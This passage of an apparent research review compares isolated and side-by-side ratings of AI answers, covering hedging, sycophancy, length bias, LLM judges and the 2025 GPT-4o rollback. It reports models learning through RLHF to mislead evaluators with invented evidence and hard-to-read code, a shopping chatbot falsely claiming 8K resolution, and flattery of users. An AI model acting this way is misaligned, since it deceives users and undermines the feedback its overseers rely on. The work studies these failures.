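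These differences are small, and annotators who reject hedged texts may just be rejecting worse answers. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time.

A fairer test keeps the answer the same and changes only the hedge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports such a test on reward models, all of which scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with uncertainty. An ideal reward model would do the opposite. But reward models can pick up biases that annotators don't have, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

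Missed errors are enough to discourage hedging, even if annotators have nothing against it. Suppose they give a plain answer a 6 out of 7, or a 2 if they notice that it is wrong, and always give a hedged answer a 4. If a share w of the model's answers is wrong, and annotators notice a share d of the errors, then plain answers average

6 − 4wd

and hedging pays only if wd is more than one half. If annotators notice every error, the model does best to hedge whenever it is wrong more than half the time, which is sensible. If they notice fewer than half of the errors, plain answers always score higher, even on questions the model never gets right.

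Side-by-side choices lead to the same result. If annotators prefer the plain version of an answer unless they notice that it is wrong, they choose the hedged version with probability wd, so the hedged version is again chosen more often only if wd is more than one half. Harsher ratings for confident mistakes would lower that threshold, but in side-by-side choices it makes no difference how strongly annotators object to a mistake, because each choice counts the same.

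Seeing two different answers side by side may not help annotators favor the honest one either. If one answer is that a limescale deposit is rust and the other is "I don't know what it is," the annotator sees nothing that contradicts the false claim.

Hosking and colleagues found that answers people rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores (correlation 0.68). Good answers may just sound more assertive. But at the same level of quality, answers from Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from the other models. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

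Not all judges dislike hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Developers who replace annotators with an LLM judge may therefore get the opposite bias.

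### Flattering the user

Honesty also includes correcting users who are wrong instead of agreeing with them, and researchers call the failure to do this sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

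Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how many percentage points more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

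| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's preference data** | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| **Community Alignment** | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the three datasets, people favored agreement more when the user had a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own requests. They may notice that an answer takes their side in an argument and like it for that reason. If so, the problem is what they want from an answer, and better fact-checking wouldn't solve it.

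All three datasets come from side-by-side choices, so the differences between them must have other causes. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these differences in judges and instructions affect how much people reward agreement. The datasets also contain different requests and answers, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

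Human preferences may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that models learn to imitate earlier in training. It measures how closely each matches a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers associate with sycophancy. The preference data were not consistently more sycophantic.

Annotators who have no wish for flattery can also reward it, because they can't tell that the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a user's mistaken claim and two answers, one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. None of them was the user, so they had no reason to enjoy the flattery.

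Annotators usually preferred the answer that corrected the misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They could see that the answers contradicted each other, but on hard questions they couldn't always tell which was right.

Seeing both answers probably still helped. An annotator who sees only the flattering answer sees the model agree with the user, with no sign of a dispute. Side-by-side evaluation should therefore help more against flattery than against unwarranted certainty, if the other answer corrects the user. This is a prediction, because Sharma and colleagues didn't collect ratings of single answers.

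The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored the convincing flattery above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattery, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattery still scored higher 45% of the time.

The reward models tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favored agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favored jargon and vague statements much more. A developer whose trained model has become vague therefore can't assume that annotators liked vagueness.

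### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

A model can also mislead people by making a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. They had people judge the output of two small models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs.

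Thirty-five people with experience of careful reading judged the answers about passages, and ten students judged the programs. Everyone saw one output at a time. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage and choose between two possible answers to the question. The students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more when they were right.

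| What the reward in training was based on | Change in how often people approved an output | How often people judged wrongly, before and after training | How often people approved wrong outputs, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passages: votes from Chatbot Arena** | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Passages: judgments of answers to such questions** | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
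| **Programs: two simple tests** | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training the models made people approve their outputs more often, but barely made the outputs more correct. People misjudged the outputs of one version of the passage model 58.5% of the time after it was trained, which is worse than chance.

The passage model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The researchers simulated human feedback for this model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average.

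Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so people with more time would probably have caught more errors. But the second version of the passage model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and approval of its wrong answers still rose by 24.1 points, about as much as for the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The Chatbot Arena votes used in training were side-by-side choices, but training on them didn't stop the model from becoming misleading. The people who later judged its answers one at a time didn't notice. Wen and colleagues didn't set out to compare the formats, though, and didn't have anyone judge the trained model's answers side by side.

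Today's models are far more capable than these and make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that as machine translation systems improved, the remaining errors became subtler, and crowdworkers' judgments agreed poorly with experts'.

### When both formats catch the error

None of this applies when an error is easy to check. In one example published by Bansal and colleagues, the question was who has scored the most goals for Manchester United. One answer named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, and the other named "Sir. Ralph Chapman", with 414. In isolation, the correct answer got a 7 and the false one a 1. All three workers who compared the answers chose the correct one, and one mentioned having checked on Google. Each answer contained a single claim that a quick search could settle, so seeing a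 second answer added nothing.

Annotators can also catch errors when the request contains the facts needed to check the answer. In another example, the request was for a description of a restaurant based on a few facts, including that it served English food and was expensive. One answer called it an "English-speaking restaurant" with "a range of prices". Raters who saw this answer alone noticed the mistakes and gave it a 4, while the more accurate description got a 6. When three workers compared the two side by side, two chose the more accurate one, and the third chose the one with the mistakes because it "flows better".

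Bansal and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate agreement between the formats, so they can't be used to estimate how often the formats agree. But they fit the idea that the format matters little once annotators can easily detect an error.

Experts can detect more errors in either format because they already know much of what a crowdworker would have to look up. But even the professional translators missed many accuracy errors when they saw one translation at a time.

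## How each format weighs length, fluency and confident tone

Comparing two answers can help an annotator notice a missing step or a false claim in one of them. The main objection to side-by-side evaluation is that it also draws attention to every other visible difference, such as length, number of headings or how certain each answer sounds, even when these don't matter to the request.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park et al., 2024) illustrates the objection with a job interview. An interviewer has to choose between two research engineers. Alice speaks more fluently, but Bob may have stronger technical skills. With both in the room, the interviewer may pick Alice for her fluency. The paper cites research from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by considering only some of the information.

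In Hsee's experiment with the two programmers, by contrast, students who compared the candidates gave more weight to programming experience than students who saw only one. Experience was harder to judge than the other quality and more relevant to the job.

### Adding a distractor to the losing answer

A distractor feature is one that sways a judgment despite being irrelevant to the criterion. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on LLM judges: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone). The judges, two small and two large open models from the Llama and Qwen families, either scored one answer from 1 to 7 or compared two and chose A, B or a tie. The researchers ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and combined the results.

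One of the two datasets was MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions with answers from six older chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had another model add a distractor to the losing answer without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. In one example, an arithmetic puzzle whose correct answer is 38, a plain but wrong answer became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

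The table shows how often the rewritten answer overtook the one the judge had preferred, averaged over the four judges.

| Distractor added | Isolated scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Assertiveness** | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| **Prolixity** | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| **Sycophancy** | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judge models weren't reliably harder to sway. The large Llama model reversed its comparisons more often than the small one (37.8% against 32.8%), while the Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on isolated scores.

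Not every reversal is a mistake, because a politer or more elaborate answer can be better in open-ended conversation. The experiment also lacks a control that rewrites answers without adding a distractor, and LLM judges can be unstable even without distractors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect sensitivity to any rewriting.

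The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has a clearer standard. It contains 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as how many paragraphs to write. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting. Both answers in a pair followed all three instructions, and one also had a distractor, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Ties in isolated scores | Ties in comparisons |
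|---|---|---|
| **Small Llama** | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| **Large Llama** | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| **Small Qwen** | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| **Large Qwen** | 88.0% | 7.3% |

However, some rewrites may have changed more than the tone. In one published example, the request was for more than five words in capitals. The plain answer had 9 and the assertive one had 22. Both complied, but a judge comparing them could have thought the assertive answer complied more fully.

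### Robust scores or coarse ones

The distractors may have had little effect on isolated scores because the judges ignored them, or because the scale was too coarse to record their effect. Suppose confident wording adds a tenth of a point in both formats. If a judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, and the unrounded scores are spread evenly, the plain and confident versions of an answer will tie about 90% of the time. A judge that compares them without rounding will pick the confident version every time. The tie rates would then look much like those in the table, even though the distractor had the same weight in both formats.

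Rounding would also reduce the number of reversals on MT-Bench. If the losing answer initially scores 5 and the winner scores 6, the loser has to reach 7 to overtake it. A distractor that adds less than a whole point can therefore produce a tie but not a reversal.

Tripathi and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it. This normally yields a decimal that two different texts would rarely share, but they don't explain why so many scores were identical, so it isn't clear how much rounding took place.

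Another of their experiments gives better evidence that isolated scoring was more robust. The researchers paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them, then made the faulty answer more assertive. With the two large models as judges, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of isolated scores barely changed. Coarse scoring can't easily explain this, because a bonus for assertiveness large enough to erase the gap between the scores would have made isolated scoring less accurate too. These judges therefore seem to have given an assertive tone more weight, relative to following instructions, when they compared answers than when they scored them in isolation.

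Ties are only useful when the answers are equally good. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing the two. The isolated scores ran from 0 to 100, but the model used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. Only 3.9% tied when it compared the answers.

When GPT-5 scored each answer alone, it gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores supplied with the data favored one. When it compared the answers side by side, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with reference scores far apart. GPT-5 could therefore recognize many real differences that did not appear in its isolated scores.

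Yagubyan interprets a similar gap the opposite way, concluding that comparison can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. The study's two judges gave competing answers nearly the same average scores, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, yet still chose winners. But the study has no independent measure of which answers were better, and both answers in a typical pair scored above 9, which left little room on the scale to record a difference.

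These results are compatible because a judge that often gives tied scores when rating answers one at a time will ignore both meaningless flourishes and modest improvements in substance. Which matters more depends on whether the answers differ mostly in style or in quality.

### Ordinary answers and deceptive ones

Jeong and colleagues found in 2024 that the better format depends on the answers being compared. They tested LLM judges on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the request and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often three of the judges agreed with the human verdicts.

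| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pairs, isolated scores** | 51.6% | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| **Ordinary pairs, comparison** | 60.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| **Ordinary pairs, PREPAIR** | 61.4% | 65.3% | 69.5% |
| **Deceptive pairs, isolated scores** | 52.4% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| **Deceptive pairs, comparison** | 36.1% | 77.7% | 85.9% |
| **Deceptive pairs, PREPAIR** | 54.2% | 80.9% | 86.2% |

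Comparison did better on ordinary pairs, but isolated scoring did better on deceptive ones. On the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the deceptive answer in almost two thirds of comparisons, while its isolated scores were barely better than chance. The advantage of isolated scoring on these pairs shrank from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5 with GPT-4 and 2 with GPT-4o, which is a difference of six verdicts on 319 pairs. All three models are old, and the trend suggests that this weakness of comparison may be much smaller in current judges.

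Whole-number scores often tie, which may have put isolated scoring at a disadvantage on the ordinary pairs. The researchers therefore also used 358 pairs from the chat portion of RewardBench, with scores fine enough to separate the answers and no ties in the human verdicts. Comparison still did better, by 12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7 for GPT-4 and 4 for GPT-4o, so coarse scoring doesn't explain its whole advantage.

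The judge sometimes chose the deceptive answer even after noticing its faults. The researchers had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's faults. In the terms used for annotators, these faults had high detectability but were given too little weight.

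Their remedy, PREPAIR, combines the formats in three steps:

1. The judge sees the request and one answer, and writes an assessment of it.
2. In a separate run, it does the same for the other answer.
3. It sees both answers and both assessments, and chooses the better answer.

In one case, the task was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, while the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it noted that the task was to give a single example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

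The researchers also tried a version in which the judge wrote separate assessments with both answers in view. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised accuracy on deceptive pairs only from 36.1% to 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for PREPAIR. Hiding the other answer therefore seems to have mattered more than writing the assessments. With GPT-4o, both versions reached 86.2%. But PREPAIR needs an extra run for each answer, and on ordinary pairs it made GPT-4 slightly less accurate than direct comparison did.

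### From LLM judges to people

Both studies used only LLM judges, so their results would apply to people only if people were drawn to the same features. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that even among LLM judges, the bias towards long answers varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

People and LLM judges also weigh faults differently. Li and colleagues estimated that, when two answers differ only in their number of severe errors, GPT-4-Turbo has a 76% chance of preferring the one with fewer, compared with 63% for users of Chatbot Arena. For minor errors, both figures were close to 50%.

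An LLM judge that scores one answer at a time usually has no memory of earlier answers, so it judges each answer in more isolation than any paid annotator does. Its scores are also steadier than those of the crowdworkers in the study by Tang and colleagues, whose ratings shifted by almost a point within a week.

Because of this inconsistency, human ratings in isolation may offer less protection against small biases than the LLM judges' ties suggest. If a consistent judge rounds its scores, an extra tenth of a point for confident wording will usually disappear. But if annotators' ratings vary randomly by a point or so, that tenth will sometimes raise a rating to the next score. The bias will then show up in the average of thousands of ratings, and a reward model trained on them can learn it.

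People may be better than LLM judges at discounting features they think shouldn't count. LLM judges told to consider only formatting still favored assertive answers. Li and Hsee's work on justifiability suggests that people give less weight to a feature they consider illegitimate once a comparison makes its influence obvious. But people have to read carefully to notice that influence, and *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

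### Length and formatting in public votes

Sites like this provide most of the evidence about people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to estimate the role of style in votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran. The method, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, Δ_f is the difference between their answers on a feature f, such as length, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The method uses relative differences, so 20 extra words count for more between two short answers than between two long ones.

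*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reports weights of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. If two chatbots are otherwise evenly matched, an advantage of one standard deviation in relative length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in bold text raises it to only 50.3%.

Friendly and enthusiastic answers also did somewhat better than neutral ones after adjustment for length and formatting. In the raw votes, very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These tone categories measure warmth rather than confidence, so they don't show whether assertive wording wins votes.

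Length also had a large effect on the human votes in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, but acknowledges that there could be another explanation.

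The most recent figures come from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyzed 137,293 votes from the French site. The table shows how much the odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature, after adjustment for the other features and for which chatbot wrote the answer.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning |
|---|---|
| **Variety of vocabulary** | +16.8% |
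| **Bold text** | +11.0% |
| **Length** | +8.3% |
| **Headings** | +6.8% |
| **Lists** | +1.7% (not significant) |

Length had less effect in the French study than on Chatbot Arena, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the French study measured absolute rather than relative differences. Long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, so the model has to divide their shared effect among the three. Length mattered more among shorter answers, where an advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if readers want enough detail but not too much.

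The effect of bold text was also much smaller in conversations with several exchanges (+3.1%) than in those with one (+15.8%). People who continue a conversation may read more closely, but they may also ask different kinds of questions. The effect of style also varies with the task. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, the site stopped adjusting for style by default in its ranking of search answers in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

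Length and formatting may contribute to quality, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make it easier to use. If style control removed only bias, the adjusted rankings should match tests of ability better than the raw ones, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this across 38 models. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance, but adjusting for style may well discard some information about quality.

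### Length when people see one answer

All these votes come from side-by-side choices, so they show that length and formatting matter in comparisons, but not that these qualities matter more there than when each response is rated alone.

People also respond to length when they see only one answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely an AI's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. The study measured confidence rather than overall ratings, but an annotator who trusts a padded answer more will probably rate it higher.

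Bansal and colleagues found no effect of length in either format, but they tested only answers of about 50 words. Chatbots now write much longer answers (the median in the French votes was 691 tokens), and the prediction that length matters more when people compare answers remains untested at those lengths.

### Fluency when every model writes well

Fluency should have about the same weight in both formats because annotators don't need a second answer to judge it. Most adults have read enough to see that something is wrong with "Limescale it is removing with the vinegar", and they know that the best possible result is zero grammatical errors.

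A quality can have a high weight and still rarely decide between two answers. In the earlier worked example, a quality's contribution was its weight times the difference between the answers. Suppose fluency has a weight of 0.6. If one answer is clumsy and the other polished, so that they differ in fluency by 1, fluency contributes 0.6 and can easily decide the outcome. If both answers are well written and differ by only 0.05, it contributes 0.03.

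The French votes fit this account. Differences in readability had little effect once the researchers had adjusted for other features. But they measured readability with standard formulas based on word and sentence length, which capture how simple a text is, not whether it is fluent. These formulas also can't show what would happen if one answer were badly written. Fluency may still decide many comparisons in languages that some models write poorly.

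Vocabulary is a partial exception. Answers with more varied wording won more often, and the effect was almost as strong in longer conversations. Readers may enjoy less repetitive prose, but technical terms and specific details also make vocabulary more varied, so the content may explain some of the effect.

Jeong and colleagues point out that interviewing two engineers together can help show which is better if they speak equally well. The same should be true of chatbots that write equally well and don't differ in length, formatting or tone.

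### What the evaluability hypothesis predicts about distractors

According to the evaluability hypothesis, annotators who compare responses side by side should give more weight to some features that are poor guides to quality, such as length. Comparison should therefore favor padding as well as useful detail, so it may not always improve judgments.

This may explain why Jeong and colleagues found different results for ordinary and deceptive pairs. Ordinary answers often differ in completeness and depth, which are hard to judge alone, so comparison should help. A deceptive answer often breaks an explicit requirement, which a judge can check without a second answer. Comparison adds little weight to the broken requirement, but may add a lot to the breadth or detail that makes the answer look impressive. The list of AI applications fits this pattern, because its breadth stood out next to the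 vacuum cleaner, while a judge could check it against the request for one example without seeing the other answer.

The results for wordiness also fit the predictions, but those for assertiveness don't. Comparing answers side by side was expected to change the effect of tone little, or to reduce it if the judge knows that tone shouldn't count. Yet when Tripathi and colleagues told judges to consider only the formatting, an assertive tone still made them choose faulty answers more often in comparisons, while it had no similar effect on isolated scores.

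The judges may have treated confidence as a sign of quality when choosing between two answers, or the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. Evaluability is a theory about what people know before they judge, and it may not describe language models well. The prediction about tone could still be right for people.

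## Deciding which judgment to trust when the formats disagree

Suppose annotators rate the polished kettle answer higher when they see each answer alone, but choose the plain one when they see both side by side. A developer can conclude that annotators weigh tone and completeness differently in the two formats, but not which weighting is right.

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, call such a reversal an internal inconsistency, meaning that people's preferences shift when something irrelevant changes. Calling either judgment a mistake requires a standard that comes from neither format. In their experiments, they used how happy people turned out to be with what they got. For AI answers, the developer has to set the standard by deciding how much each quality should count.

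### More information

The obvious argument for side-by-side evaluation is that it gives annotators more information. Someone who has read both kettle answers knows everything a reader of only the polished one knows, plus the soak. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this argument far too simple in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018). A reply with the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2018) sets out his objections, but its writer would still rather have full information and work out for himself what matters.

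Comparison is clearly better when one option has everything the other has and more. Sunstein gives an example involving packages of baseball cards, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2018). Inexperienced traders who saw only one package offered more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones. Those who saw both packages offered more for the larger one. Experienced traders also reversed their preference, though less sharply. The isolated judgment is hard to defend here, because a buyer can throw the extra cards away.

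AI answers seldom differ so neatly. An extra paragraph takes time to read, and a reader can't throw it away before reading it.

### Too much weight on the contrast

Sunstein argues that people judging an option in isolation may ignore a quality that matters because they can't evaluate it, while a side-by-side comparison may lead them to give a quality too much weight just because they can evaluate it, even if it hardly affects anyone's life. For example, a dictionary with 20,000 entries looks better than one with 10,000 when the two are compared, but as Marginal Revolution points out, the bigger book is heavier and slower to search, and its owner may never need the extra words.

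Showing annotators a second answer adds information selectively, because it draws their attention to whatever differs between the two. Sunstein would often prefer what he calls global evaluation, which considers all the options rather than just two, but he concedes that it often isn't feasible.

Sellers can exploit both formats. If people will judge a product alone, sellers can display a good feature that anyone can judge and describe a poor one in terms few people understand. If people will compare products, sellers can advertise a big lead on a number that sounds important. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone intending it, since training on isolated ratings may produce pleasant but incomplete answers, and training on comparisons may produce long, padded ones.

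Comparison can also change how good both options look. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc in which better-than-average products looked less attractive together than alone, while worse-than-average products looked more attractive together. For example, a free trip to Paris seems less appealing when Hawaii is also on offer, because Paris has no beach. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to release should therefore be wary of ratings that annotators gave with another answer in view.

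### Differences that vanish after the choice

An experiment by Hsee and Zhang supports Sunstein's worry. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw only one figure and said how they would feel.

| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
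|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Happiness, four figures shown together** | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| **Happiness, one figure shown** | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected selling 240 copies to make them much happier than selling 80. Among students who saw only one figure, the difference was small and not statistically significant. But students in both formats expected to feel bad about selling no copies. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as 80 against 240, but not differences between something good and something bad. When they replaced sales with a professor's grade, which students can easily judge without a comparison, the two formats gave almost the same results.

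In another experiment, 243 students in China took part in a task with real rewards. The options were to write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or to write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose for others. They were told to make the others as happy as possible and knew that the others would never hear of the alternative, and 65% of them chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Among students who were simply given one of the options, those who got the success and the smaller chocolate were much happier (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4).

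An annotator who compares two answers is in much the same position as the students who chose for others, because the annotator sees both answers but the user will see only one. The annotator may choose an answer for three extra examples that make no difference to the person who reads it.

However, the argument relies on isolated ratings to measure how people really feel. Someone who has sold 80 poetry books and someone who has sold 240 may both circle a 7 or an 8, even if one is happier, because neither has anything to compare their happiness with. If so, part of the gap in the table exists because the ratings miss real differences in happiness. Imprecise ratings can't easily explain the chocolate experiment, in which the isolated ratings favored the opposite option by about three points.

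Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. They replicated the poetry book result, but not the result on how people feel after a task involving lists of positive or negative words. People who compared the tasks didn't consistently overestimate how much the number of words would matter. The original word experiment measured feelings after a real task, whereas the poetry book was imaginary. The replication therefore supports the claim that comparison makes people more sensitive to amounts, but gives less support to the claim that it makes them wrong about their actual experience. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists no other attempt, so the chocolate experiment still needs to be replicated.

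### What matters to someone who reads one answer

Hsee and Zhang advise people to choose in the format in which they will later experience the result. Someone buying loudspeakers should listen to each pair in a separate room, because they will have only one pair at home. Someone buying a dress for a party where guests will compare dresses should compare them in the shop.

This advice favors isolated evaluation for pleasantness and readability. Most users read one answer to a request, and whether it is pleasant depends on how they experience it. If annotators notice that one answer flows slightly better only when they see both, the difference probably won't matter to a user. A developer whose users routinely compare answers from several chatbots has less reason to follow this advice.

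The same advice fails for correctness. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a painkiller and the user takes it, the harm doesn't depend on how the answer seemed. Hsee and Zhang allow for such cases. They say an admissions officer who wants the students with the greatest academic potential should compare applicants, because the aim is to learn a fact about them, not to enjoy reading their applications.

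Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how much satisfaction and benefit can differ. They trained small chatbots to advise shoppers played by another language model, which also judged the service. The shoppers had to rely on the chatbot to learn the features of three products. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

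When the judge gave feedback right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the shoppers' average score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the judge first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, satisfaction and the shoppers' scores both rose. In both conditions, the training data came from comparisons between two conversations, so comparison alone didn't protect the shoppers.

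An incomplete answer can also cause problems that the user notices only after following it. Someone who follows the polished kettle answer, which leaves out the soaking and second boil that another answer mentions, may end up with a kettle full of limescale and tea that tastes of vinegar. An annotator who compares the two answers is more likely to notice the missing steps beforehand, so a single-answer judgment doesn't deserve more trust just because the user also sees only one answer.

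If a longer answer contains nothing more that the user needs, it seems better only when annotators see it beside a shorter one, and it takes the user longer to read. Preferring the fuller answer can therefore correct a judgment in some pairs but distort it in others.

### The update that users liked

A real user's thumbs up rates a single answer, in ordinary use, to a question that user asked. It would be close to ideal feedback if user experience were the right standard for every quality. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, shows what such feedback can miss.

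On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a later, longer account, it wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

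Comparisons wouldn't necessarily have been safer, since pre-release tests that included side-by-side preferences had also looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision. Both formats measured whether people liked the answers, and the company treated this as a measure of whether the answers were good for them.

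Users also sometimes approve of conversations that may do them more serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's view of reality or in which the user handed over moral judgments and personal decisions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, these got a thumbs up more often than average. Yet some users who had sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers point out that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

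User experience remains a good standard for judging whether an answer is pleasant to read. For flattery, a developer has to decide whether to count the user's reaction when they read the answer or their view a month later.

### What the annotators are for

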